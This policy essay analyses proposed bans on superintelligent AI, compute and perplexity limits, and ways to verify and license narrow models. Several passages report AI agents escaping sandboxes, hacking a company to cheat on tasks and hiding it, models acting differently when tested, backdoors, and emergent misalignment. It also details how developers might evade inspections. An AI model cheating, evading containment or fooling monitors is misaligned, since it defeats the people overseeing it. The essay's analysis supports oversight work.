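MIRI's plan depends on stopping before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous just to run, or one that can do much of AI development. If such a model existed, the rules would have to cover use as well. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer.

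There are good reasons to think this has changed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off training environment. Anthropic estimates that AI now leads about a quarter of its research. Kinniment and colleagues write that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so evaluators might not notice when a model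 crosses the line.

However, none of these events was a catastrophe, and people still supervise the research and choose its goals. RAND's researchers judged in August 2026 that AI had not crossed most of the dangerous thresholds for biological weapons. Some of the worrying behaviour may also come from unreleased models. OpenAI's pause concerned its most capable systems, which may not have been on sale.

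There is only weak evidence that a product already on sale could cause a catastrophe by itself. The evidence for concern about the use of these products in AI research is much stronger, so a treaty drafted now should probably include some control over how large companies use their models.

Such control would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing forbidden work. Slow cables wouldn't help, because the forbidden work would itself consist of running a model. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how much they miss. Aguirre describes chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing permission. These would make it easy to switch off a model on a company's servers, but they wouldn't show the regulator what the model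 was being used for.

As a fallback, MIRI's draft requires owners to power off their chips if inspectors can't get sufficient assurance that the chips aren't being used for prohibited activities. The public could then lose access to chatbots even though the agreement doesn't ban them.

### Would the Sanders–Casar bill ban GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The sponsors' summary counts a system as superintelligence if it matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so if Astra does qualify as AGI, that definition already covered a product on sale.

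Brockman had a commercial interest in praising the model, and a court wouldn't have to believe him. But a prosecutor would have other evidence, such as Astra getting 49 out of 50 physics calculations right. OpenAI's lawyers could reply with a list of jobs that Astra can't do. The court would then have to decide how many fields make "a broad range", which the summary doesn't specify. The prosecutor could also use the clause about easy modification to count whatever Astra could do with better scaffolding.

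Sanders himself seems to mean something narrower. In a post on X that Axios quotes, he described superintelligence as an artificial mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently and beyond human control. A model that only equals people wouldn't qualify, nor would one its developer can reliably switch off. Two other measures in the summary support this reading: the sponsors would separately pause the development of advanced AI, and they want the new department to monitor frontier systems throughout their lives. These measures wouldn't have much purpose if the leading models were already banned as superintelligence.

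Critics at Reason conclude that the bill outlaws today's leading models, although they rely on its list of forbidden precursor traits rather than this definition. The sponsors probably didn't intend to take away products that many of their voters use. But a judge would give more weight to the law's text than to a senator's post, and the summary contains no grandfather clause. The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by deleting "match or" from the definition and stating what happens to models released before the law takes effect.

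If Astra counted as superintelligence, OpenAI couldn't deploy it, and the department would supervise its destruction. If it didn't, the department might still require OpenAI to remove particular abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing an ability usually takes further training. A country that adopted both this bill and MIRI's cap would therefore need an exception for training that makes a model safer, and companies would try to use it for other improvements. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful.

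### How a fixed compute limit weakens

Even if nobody touches the old models, the ones that developers can legally train will improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run at the limit would, after t years, achieve as much as a larger run does today:

equivalent compute today = 10^24 × 3^t

| Years from now | A 10^24 FLOP run would match today's run of | Matching today's 10^24 FLOP run would take |
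|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |

After four years, a developer could legally train a model equivalent to one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, or four times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A reduction that large takes nearly two years at the average rate of progress.

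The drafters' restrictions on research are meant to stop gains in training efficiency, but they can't do so before the agreement exists. To leave a margin, the drafters set the limit at about a third of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, a near-leading model of August 2025. If efficiency triples each year, a training run within the limit could already have matched that model by August 2026.

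The agreement's technical body could keep lowering the limit, but the exemptions for narrow AI would then matter much more. To offset four years of progress, the limit would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaFold would still be legal, but the firm that wanted to train a cancer-screening model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would now need a special exemption.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a much faster rate, estimating that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. Its figure measures the money someone spends to get answers of a certain quality, whereas MIRI's measures the operations needed to train a model. The cost of answers also falls when chips become cheaper, when engineers find more efficient ways to run a model, or when a small new model replaces a large old one. A legal limit on training counts operations, so cheaper chips don't help a developer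 stay under it. Anyone who applied the 13-fold rate to the 10^24 line would conclude that it weakens almost 29,000-fold in four years instead of 81-fold.

The cost figure is more relevant to models that are already legal. As running them gets cheaper, the same budget pays for more copies or more attempts at each problem. A ban on new models and MIRI's restrictions on research into better AI chips would remove two causes of falling costs, but engineers could still lower costs by writing more efficient software for running old models.

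Neither figure fully accounts for the gains from newer training methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. A limit on pretraining compute alone would miss much of that acceleration.

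### Limits based on perplexity

One response is to limit what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text it has never seen and records the probability, p, that the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

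loss = average of −log p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely choices. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI tests its models on internal code kept out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

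Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman turned the measure into a policy proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

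A perplexity limit would appeal to regulators mainly because better algorithms don't weaken it as they do a compute limit. A company that needs only a third of the computation to reach a certain loss is still bound by the same limit. Loss also falls gradually during training, so a developer could stop a run before it crossed the limit. Existing models would stay in use because the proposal concerns future development.

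But Altman and Brockman don't give a number for the first limit, and Constantin notes that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are adequate, but too harsh if somebody independent decides.

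Choosing a number would be difficult in any case. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's point that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. OpenAI can only tell that 0.76 was important because its models have already passed it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit because it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. In an example The Rupture Brief takes from his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards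 more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

An analysis of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much a cap would miss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from two things, its release date and the perplexity of the base model it was built on:

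score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The value of c, the rate at which models improve when perplexity stays the same, was 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models were gaining 13.3. A perplexity cap would therefore have left about 52 per cent of the progress untouched (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into post-training. In that case, progress could slow by less than half.

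Kaplan also objects that the companies' scores aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. This problem seems easier to fix. Ivanov adjusted for the different ways models divide text into tokens, and got similar results whether he tested the models on code, web pages or other text. An outside evaluator could make the same adjustment and use a text that no developer had seen.

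Cheating is a harder problem. Companies normally want a model's perplexity to be low, but a cap would give them a reason to inflate it. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could be extremely capable at everything else. An evaluator would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

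A limit on the total computation that a company uses to make AI more capable could cover the post-training that perplexity misses. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose such a limit in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, and a long series of separate post-training runs on a grandfathered model would all count toward it. They would treat doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore activities that use very little computation. Companies could use the rest of their chips for safety research and for serving customers, so the bank's programmers could keep their assistant. But better algorithms would let a company achieve more each year within the same limit, as they do under MIRI's, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it.

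## Can anyone verify that an exempted system is still narrow?

Exemptions for science and medicine, unlike one for a bank's coding assistant, often depend on a claim that the system can do little outside its field. An inspector would have to check that claim several times, because the developer could train the model on something else, use the same chips for a second project, or change the model after release. Testers could also miss an unintended ability.

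Suppose a plant-breeding institute has an exemption to train a successor to Evo 2 on crop genomes, on condition that the model handles only DNA. The model would have 40 billion parameters and train on nine trillion letters of DNA, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft forbids a run that large without an exemption.

Most narrow models would get far less scrutiny than this one. AlphaFold's training used less computation than the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft, so no inspector would check whether a model trained with so little was narrow. The draft relies on small training runs producing weak models.

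### Code and data before training

For runs that need approval, Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see the data and check the code against the list of approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body could ask for saved copies of the model during training. An exempted run would presumably be inspected at least as closely.

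The list does little to show that a model is narrow, because the same kinds of network and training procedure can learn DNA or English. The data matter much more. Nobody can read nine trillion letters, but a random sample is surprisingly effective:

chance of missing the English text = (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of passages that contain English and n is the number of passages the inspector samples. If one passage in 1,000 is English, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing none. That share would amount to nine billion letters of English, less than a quarter of the text OpenAI used for GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very weak by current standards. So if the data held enough English to make a good chatbot, inspectors would almost certainly find some of it, provided they could recognise it.

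Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer could disguise training data to hide what a model is learning to do. They suggest that inspectors could trace samples back to public databases, measure how well an existing model of the same kind predicts the data, or count how often each pattern occurs. For example, English written in a code of DNA letters would still contain some patterns far too often for real DNA, because some letters and words are much more common than others. The developer could scramble the text more thoroughly, but that would make it harder for a model to learn from.

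The developer could also skip the training and hide a finished language model in the data. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 80 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of the institute's nine trillion letters. The training code would then only have to copy the hidden weights into place. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would require the code to follow the usual form of training:

new weights = old weights + a simple function of the gradients so far

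Inspectors could require that a model's initial weights be random, then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training run and compare the results with saved copies of the weights. If everything matched, they would have good evidence that the model had been trained from scratch, using only the data they had sampled. Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have done only limited experiments on these methods, and that someone may invent new ways to cheat.

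### What the chips are doing during training

Inspectors also need to know that the institute isn't training a chatbot alongside its genome model. MIRI's draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden cluster would have to be much larger to train a leading model in a reasonable time. They expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

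At the same speed per chip, the institute could finish its run in about 25 days on 1,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even this unusually large narrow model could be trained with fewer chips and in less time than those projects.

Recent experiments suggest that inspectors could tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip was running or training one of 17 language models, or doing one of 25 other things. Their software distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out because the chip regularly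 pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the weights, and its power draw falls when it does.

Earlier studies had also classified computing workloads successfully, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody in them was trying to deceive the observer. A government might accept training that took twice as long if that made it look like inference. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore tried disguising training in four ways. A classifier prepared for such disguises caught most of the disguised training, though it missed much of one kind until they added another rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

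*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different approach, which needs no examples of cheating. The software learned what a chip's permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 short periods of training hidden within ordinary use of a language model, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording the permitted work, the software could learn to treat training as normal and would then raise no alarm when it happened again.

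This is a serious problem for exempted training, because the institute's permitted work is training, so any accurate recording of it would contain the activity the alarm is supposed to detect. Neither experiment tested whether electricity use can distinguish training on genomes from training on English, and two similar networks would probably be hard to tell apart. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters.

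Inspectors could instead measure how much computation took place and compare it with what the institute had declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

An electricity meter measures only total energy use. An operator can reduce the energy used per operation, for example by changing the number format, and use the energy saved for hidden work. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the researchers found that a meter alone could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the maximum possible hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent.

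If the institute's chips ran at half their capacity for 25 days, 5.9 per cent would come to about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on five trillion tokens. A real cheat might manage less than this cautious upper limit, but an inspector who relied on the meter couldn't rule out that someone had trained a small chatbot.

The institute's staff may be a better source of information, because several of them would have to know about a second project. Baker and colleagues note that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, while people could probably still get around the chip-based methods. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's plan, Scher (2025) likewise called checking chip use early-stage research.

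### Why tests cannot prove that an ability is missing

Inspectors can test the genome model once it is finished. They need to because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. Their draft lets the technical body test any model trained under its rules and use the results to decide whether the limits should change.

One convincing demonstration can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. If a model fails 300 attempts in a row, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time on attempts of that kind, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. That estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. For example, testers who asked Evo 2 only about genes would not have discovered that it could solve logic puzzles written in DNA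 letters.

Test results therefore depend on how hard testers try and on methods that may not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect that someone could invent a new prompting method that makes an old model much better at an important test. A certificate of narrowness issued in 2026 might be wrong in 2027 even if nobody had changed the model.

The model may also behave differently when inspectors are watching. Baker and colleagues mention training data that create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular input, which could spoil a safety test. Recent general models often identify a situation as a likely test, even without being trained to cheat, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Tests are more reliable for a model like AlphaFold, which can only predict a shape from a protein sequence, but such a model also has less need of testing.

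A more demanding test would be to train a copy of the genome model briefly on ordinary English, and train an untrained network of the same design on the same text. If the genome model learned no faster, it probably had little hidden knowledge of language. This would catch some abilities that prompting misses, but inspectors would have to repeat it for programming, planning and every other field that worried them.

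### Making a general model narrow

Many developers will prefer to start with a general model and remove what they don't need. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates why this is difficult. Tegmark is president of the institute behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

The researchers began with a puzzle in which a network had to determine whether certain positions in a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. The easy versions used four positions each, and the hard version combined four easy ones. Of 40 networks trained on both, 27 learned the hard version, but none of the 40 trained only on the hard version learned it, even after two billion examples. Some narrow skills may therefore be very hard to learn without broader training. The researchers call their puzzle fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to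 learn from a broad collection of text.

They then tried to turn a small general language model into a Python specialist by deleting parts of its network. After some further training on Python, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant. The skill was apparently spread across the network, with no separate Python section to keep.

Deleting parts of a general model still took less data than training a small specialist from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a larger one. Developers therefore have a reason to make specialists out of general models. An inspector would want to know what else such a specialist can do, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test this for their Python specialists.

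Another approach is to keep unwanted knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to dangerous biology from the training data. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords and, in some versions, checked those documents again with a small AI model. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training computation. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests.

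The gap in the models' knowledge was also fairly durable. They resisted relearning the missing material even when researchers retrained them on as many as 300 million tokens of it, in up to 10,000 steps. People can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could do that much retraining in about 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would hold up against a week of retraining on an unmonitored cluster. The models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

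Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Most methods leave much of the knowledge in place and only make the model less likely to use it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a more durable method, in which developers train a new network to imitate the model after unlearning. The new network learns the behaviour they want but takes on less of the unwanted knowledge.

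Filtering and unlearning usually remove one subject from a general model, but making the model narrow would require removing everything except one subject. A language model that knows nothing about viruses can still write software, negotiate and plan. These methods could make an exempted general model safer in a particular respect, but they haven't produced a model that an inspector could call narrow.

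Specialised training can even change how a general model behaves outside the speciality. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. An inspector who examined only the code would have found no difference between the two training sets. Regulators should therefore retest the whole model after specialised training, even if the training covers one small task.

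### Three meanings of a narrow model

A developer who calls a model narrow could mean that it was trained only on data from one field, that its other skills were removed, or that users can access only one of its functions. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Type of model | Example | What an inspector can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on data from one field | Crop-genome model | Random starting weights, training code and samples of data | Unexpected abilities, such as Evo 2's puzzle-solving |
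| General model with skills removed | Language model cut down to write Python | Test results and how quickly the skills return with retraining | Skills that nobody tested |
| General model behind a restricted interface | Microsoft's diagnostic panel | The program that controls what users can ask and receive | Anyone with direct access has the full general model |

Inspectors can check the first type best because they can examine what made it narrow as well as how it behaves. If a network started from random weights and learned only from DNA sequences, inspectors have good reason to believe it can't draft a contract. That training history is much stronger evidence than a long list of failed attempts to make it draft one.

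A general model with skills removed comes second. Inspectors know that it once had broad abilities, and can only estimate how many are left. They should trust a small new network trained to imitate selected behaviour more than a large one that has only gone through unlearning.

The restricted interface comes last because the model behind it is not narrow. The interface may still be a useful safeguard. A hospital system that accepts only scans and returns only a risk score gives patients and doctors no way to use the model for anything else, and an inspector can read the short program that enforces these limits. But the company's engineers could bypass that program in minutes.

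### After release

For all three types, changes after release are the hardest to verify. If the institute keeps its genome model on a monitored server, inspectors can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the weights match the approved version. They can also rerun a random sample of requests to check whether the approved model produced the answers. Neither check works on copies that people have downloaded.

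Anyone with a copy of the genome model and 16 H100s could retrain it for a week without reaching 10^22 FLOP. That much computation is enough to train it on about 42 billion letters of English, roughly the amount of text OpenAI used for GPT-2. The result would probably be a poor chatbot, and much better ones can be downloaded for free. Retraining is a greater danger when the exempted model began as a capable language model, because its owner may need to restore only a few missing skills.

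It would therefore make sense to let developers publish small models trained on data from only one field, but to keep the largest exempted models, and any built on a powerful language model, on monitored servers. Inspectors would have to treat every substantial update as a new model and repeat their checks. Keeping the institute's model on a monitored server would mean that plant breeders could no longer run it on their own computers. They would have to upload the genomes of unreleased crops, which some seed companies would refuse to do.

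## Should permission come by category or by individual licence?

The plant-breeding institute would face those inspections only if the law made it ask for permission. Lawmakers could instead create a categorical exemption, publishing a description such as "models trained from scratch on DNA alone" and letting anyone whose model fits it go ahead. Under a case-by-case licence, an authority would examine the institute's project and decide on that project alone.

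Permission by category is easy to administer, and developers know whether a model is allowed before they spend money on it. But they can also design a model to fit the category's wording. An official who grants individual licences can spot this and deal with models that nobody foresaw, though licensing is slow and the outcome depends on the official.

### When a category costs less

Lawyers treat this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. According to Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), they differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators do this in advance for a rule, while a judge does it afterwards for a standard, and drivers have to guess in the meantime. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is worth writing when the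 same situation comes up often, because the cost of writing it is spread over many cases.

A licence isn't quite a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the developer gets an answer before acting. But the authority still has to repeat the work for every applicant, so a similar calculation applies:

break-even number of systems = (cost of writing the category − cost of setting up a licensing office) ÷ (cost per licence − cost per self-check)

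In an example with invented figures, a well-researched category might cost $10 million to write, and each developer might spend $2,000 checking a model against it. A licensing office might cost $2 million to set up and $200,000 per application, including the applicant's time. The category would be cheaper above about 40 systems. For the 1,196 biological models that Epoch AI counted, the category would cost about $12 million and individual licences $241 million. For ten leading general models, the category would cost about $10 million and licences $4 million. Even if each application cost only a tenth as much, the category would still be cheaper for the biological models and licences for the general models.

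The risk of mistakes is a stronger reason than paperwork to permit small specialised models by category and license large general ones individually. Suppose a review catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. If one of 1,000 small specialised models is dangerous, the authority will refuse about 50 harmless models for a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If two of ten large general models are dangerous, the authority will have about a four-in-five chance of catching both, and will probably refuse none of the harmless ones. Fifty wrongful refusals might still be justified if the one dangerous model could help start a pandemic, which is a reason to review the riskiest biological design tools separately.

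Kaplow also points out that a rule can be complex. A category can have several conditions, as long as lawmakers settle them in advance. A compute limit is crude mainly because it has only one condition.

### Europe's two meanings of narrow

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that turn this standard into something closer to a rule. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even if it exceeds the compute threshold, because it can do just one thing with language. They also exclude models for playing chess or modelling the weather.

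Considering both compute and type of output works well for the biology models. Evo 2 is well over the compute figure but falls outside because it writes DNA rather than language. C2S-Scale falls inside because it answers in English and is built on Gemma 2, whose main training run took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A compute limit alone would treat the two models alike.

The output condition would exclude a model that only moved a robot's arms, however many jobs the robot could do. The Commission calls the criterion indicative, so it could still apply the Act's broader definition. A rough test also does less harm under the Act, because the basic duties for general-purpose models are mostly about documentation and copyright. Under a ban, misclassifying a model could end a harmless project or permit a dangerous one.

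The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The compute threshold settles most cases, and officials examine only disputed ones.

The Act uses "narrow" differently in its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. A system used in these areas can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicate applications. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to a regulator on request. Systems that profile people, such as software that ranks job applicants by their personal traits, don't qualify.

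Self-assessment makes sense for that purpose, because a program that files letters can't do an applicant much harm. But the test covers the system's part in a decision and doesn't cover what else the underlying model can do. GPT-6 Astra would be performing a "narrow procedural task" if a company used it to file letters. A ban on superintelligence that copied this phrase would exempt a leading general model because of the task it had been given.

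### American wording

The U.S. Senate bill *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, which Senator Marsha Blackburn drafted in 2026, uses a test based on ability. It would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, but its definition of a chatbot excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

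The scope of the exclusion depends on the meaning of "unable". A bank might build a helpdesk on a general model and instruct it to discuss only bank accounts. If a customer can still get it to write a poem, it is able to do other tasks, so few products built on general models would qualify under a strict reading. Under a looser reading, based only on how the software behaves in ordinary use, a developer could make a product qualify by adding a paragraph of instructions.

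No office would decide this before release. The question would come up when the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general sued, so the exclusion is worded as a category but works as one of Kaplow's standards. A ban could use the same words if it stated that the strict reading applies.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal avoid the problem in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act by using a single training compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is clear, but it doesn't account for how broad a model's abilities are. The Act would cover a successor to Evo 2 trained with 45 times as much compute, but not a general model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

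Developers above that line would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But the text before the U.S. Congress only requires developers to take part in the programme, so they could still release a model that the department reported was alarming. The bill therefore creates a duty to be tested rather than a licence. The results could still help a future licensing authority, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days.

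### What medical devices show about licensing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised medical devices that contain AI since 1995. Its list grew from 1,451 devices to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of the devices used generative AI or a large language model.

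The FDA handles so many devices partly by comparing new ones with old ones. Under a procedure called 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 per cent of the 1,247 AI devices then listed had come through 510(k) clearance. Each device gets its own decision, but most decisions rely on an earlier one, so the procedure has some of the speed of permission by category.

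Clearing medical devices because they resemble earlier ones also lets them through with little evidence about patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. Lunde attributes this partly to the reliance on earlier devices. This doesn't show that the other devices are harmful, and many may read scans accurately, but a licence may certify much less than the public assumes. An AI regulator that approved each genome model because it resembled the last one could similarly miss a new ability.

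The FDA's way of handling later changes to medical devices would be worth copying. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a significant change, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. Since 2022, American law has let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what could go wrong. Retraining a breast-screening program on images from a new scanner might fit such a plan, but training it to detect a different disease probably wouldn't.

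The plant-breeding institute could get the same kind of permission. Its licence might let it train on new crop genomes every year, up to a fixed amount of compute, but require a new application before it trained on any ordinary text. Inspectors would then not have to treat each routine update as a new model.

General models are harder to fit into this system, because a manufacturer can't easily show that a device with no fixed task is equivalent to an older one. The FDA has authorised specialised software for three decades, but it is still working out how to review general models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale.

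### The American arrangement of 2026

The process for the leading general models was much less orderly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the director of the National Security Agency to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that threshold are classified. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing.

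Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which were then unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration reportedly approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner (2026) also calls the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare.

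Secrecy is a more serious problem than the twelve-day delay, which is short for a product of that importance. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

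Secret criteria also favour large companies, because a small company can't prepare for a review when only its competitors know the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out.

An administration could also abuse its power to refuse permission. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, warns that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. Neither describes a proven case, but they share the concern despite their different politics. The Center accepts that the action against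 Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions if the government discloses them and companies can challenge them in court.

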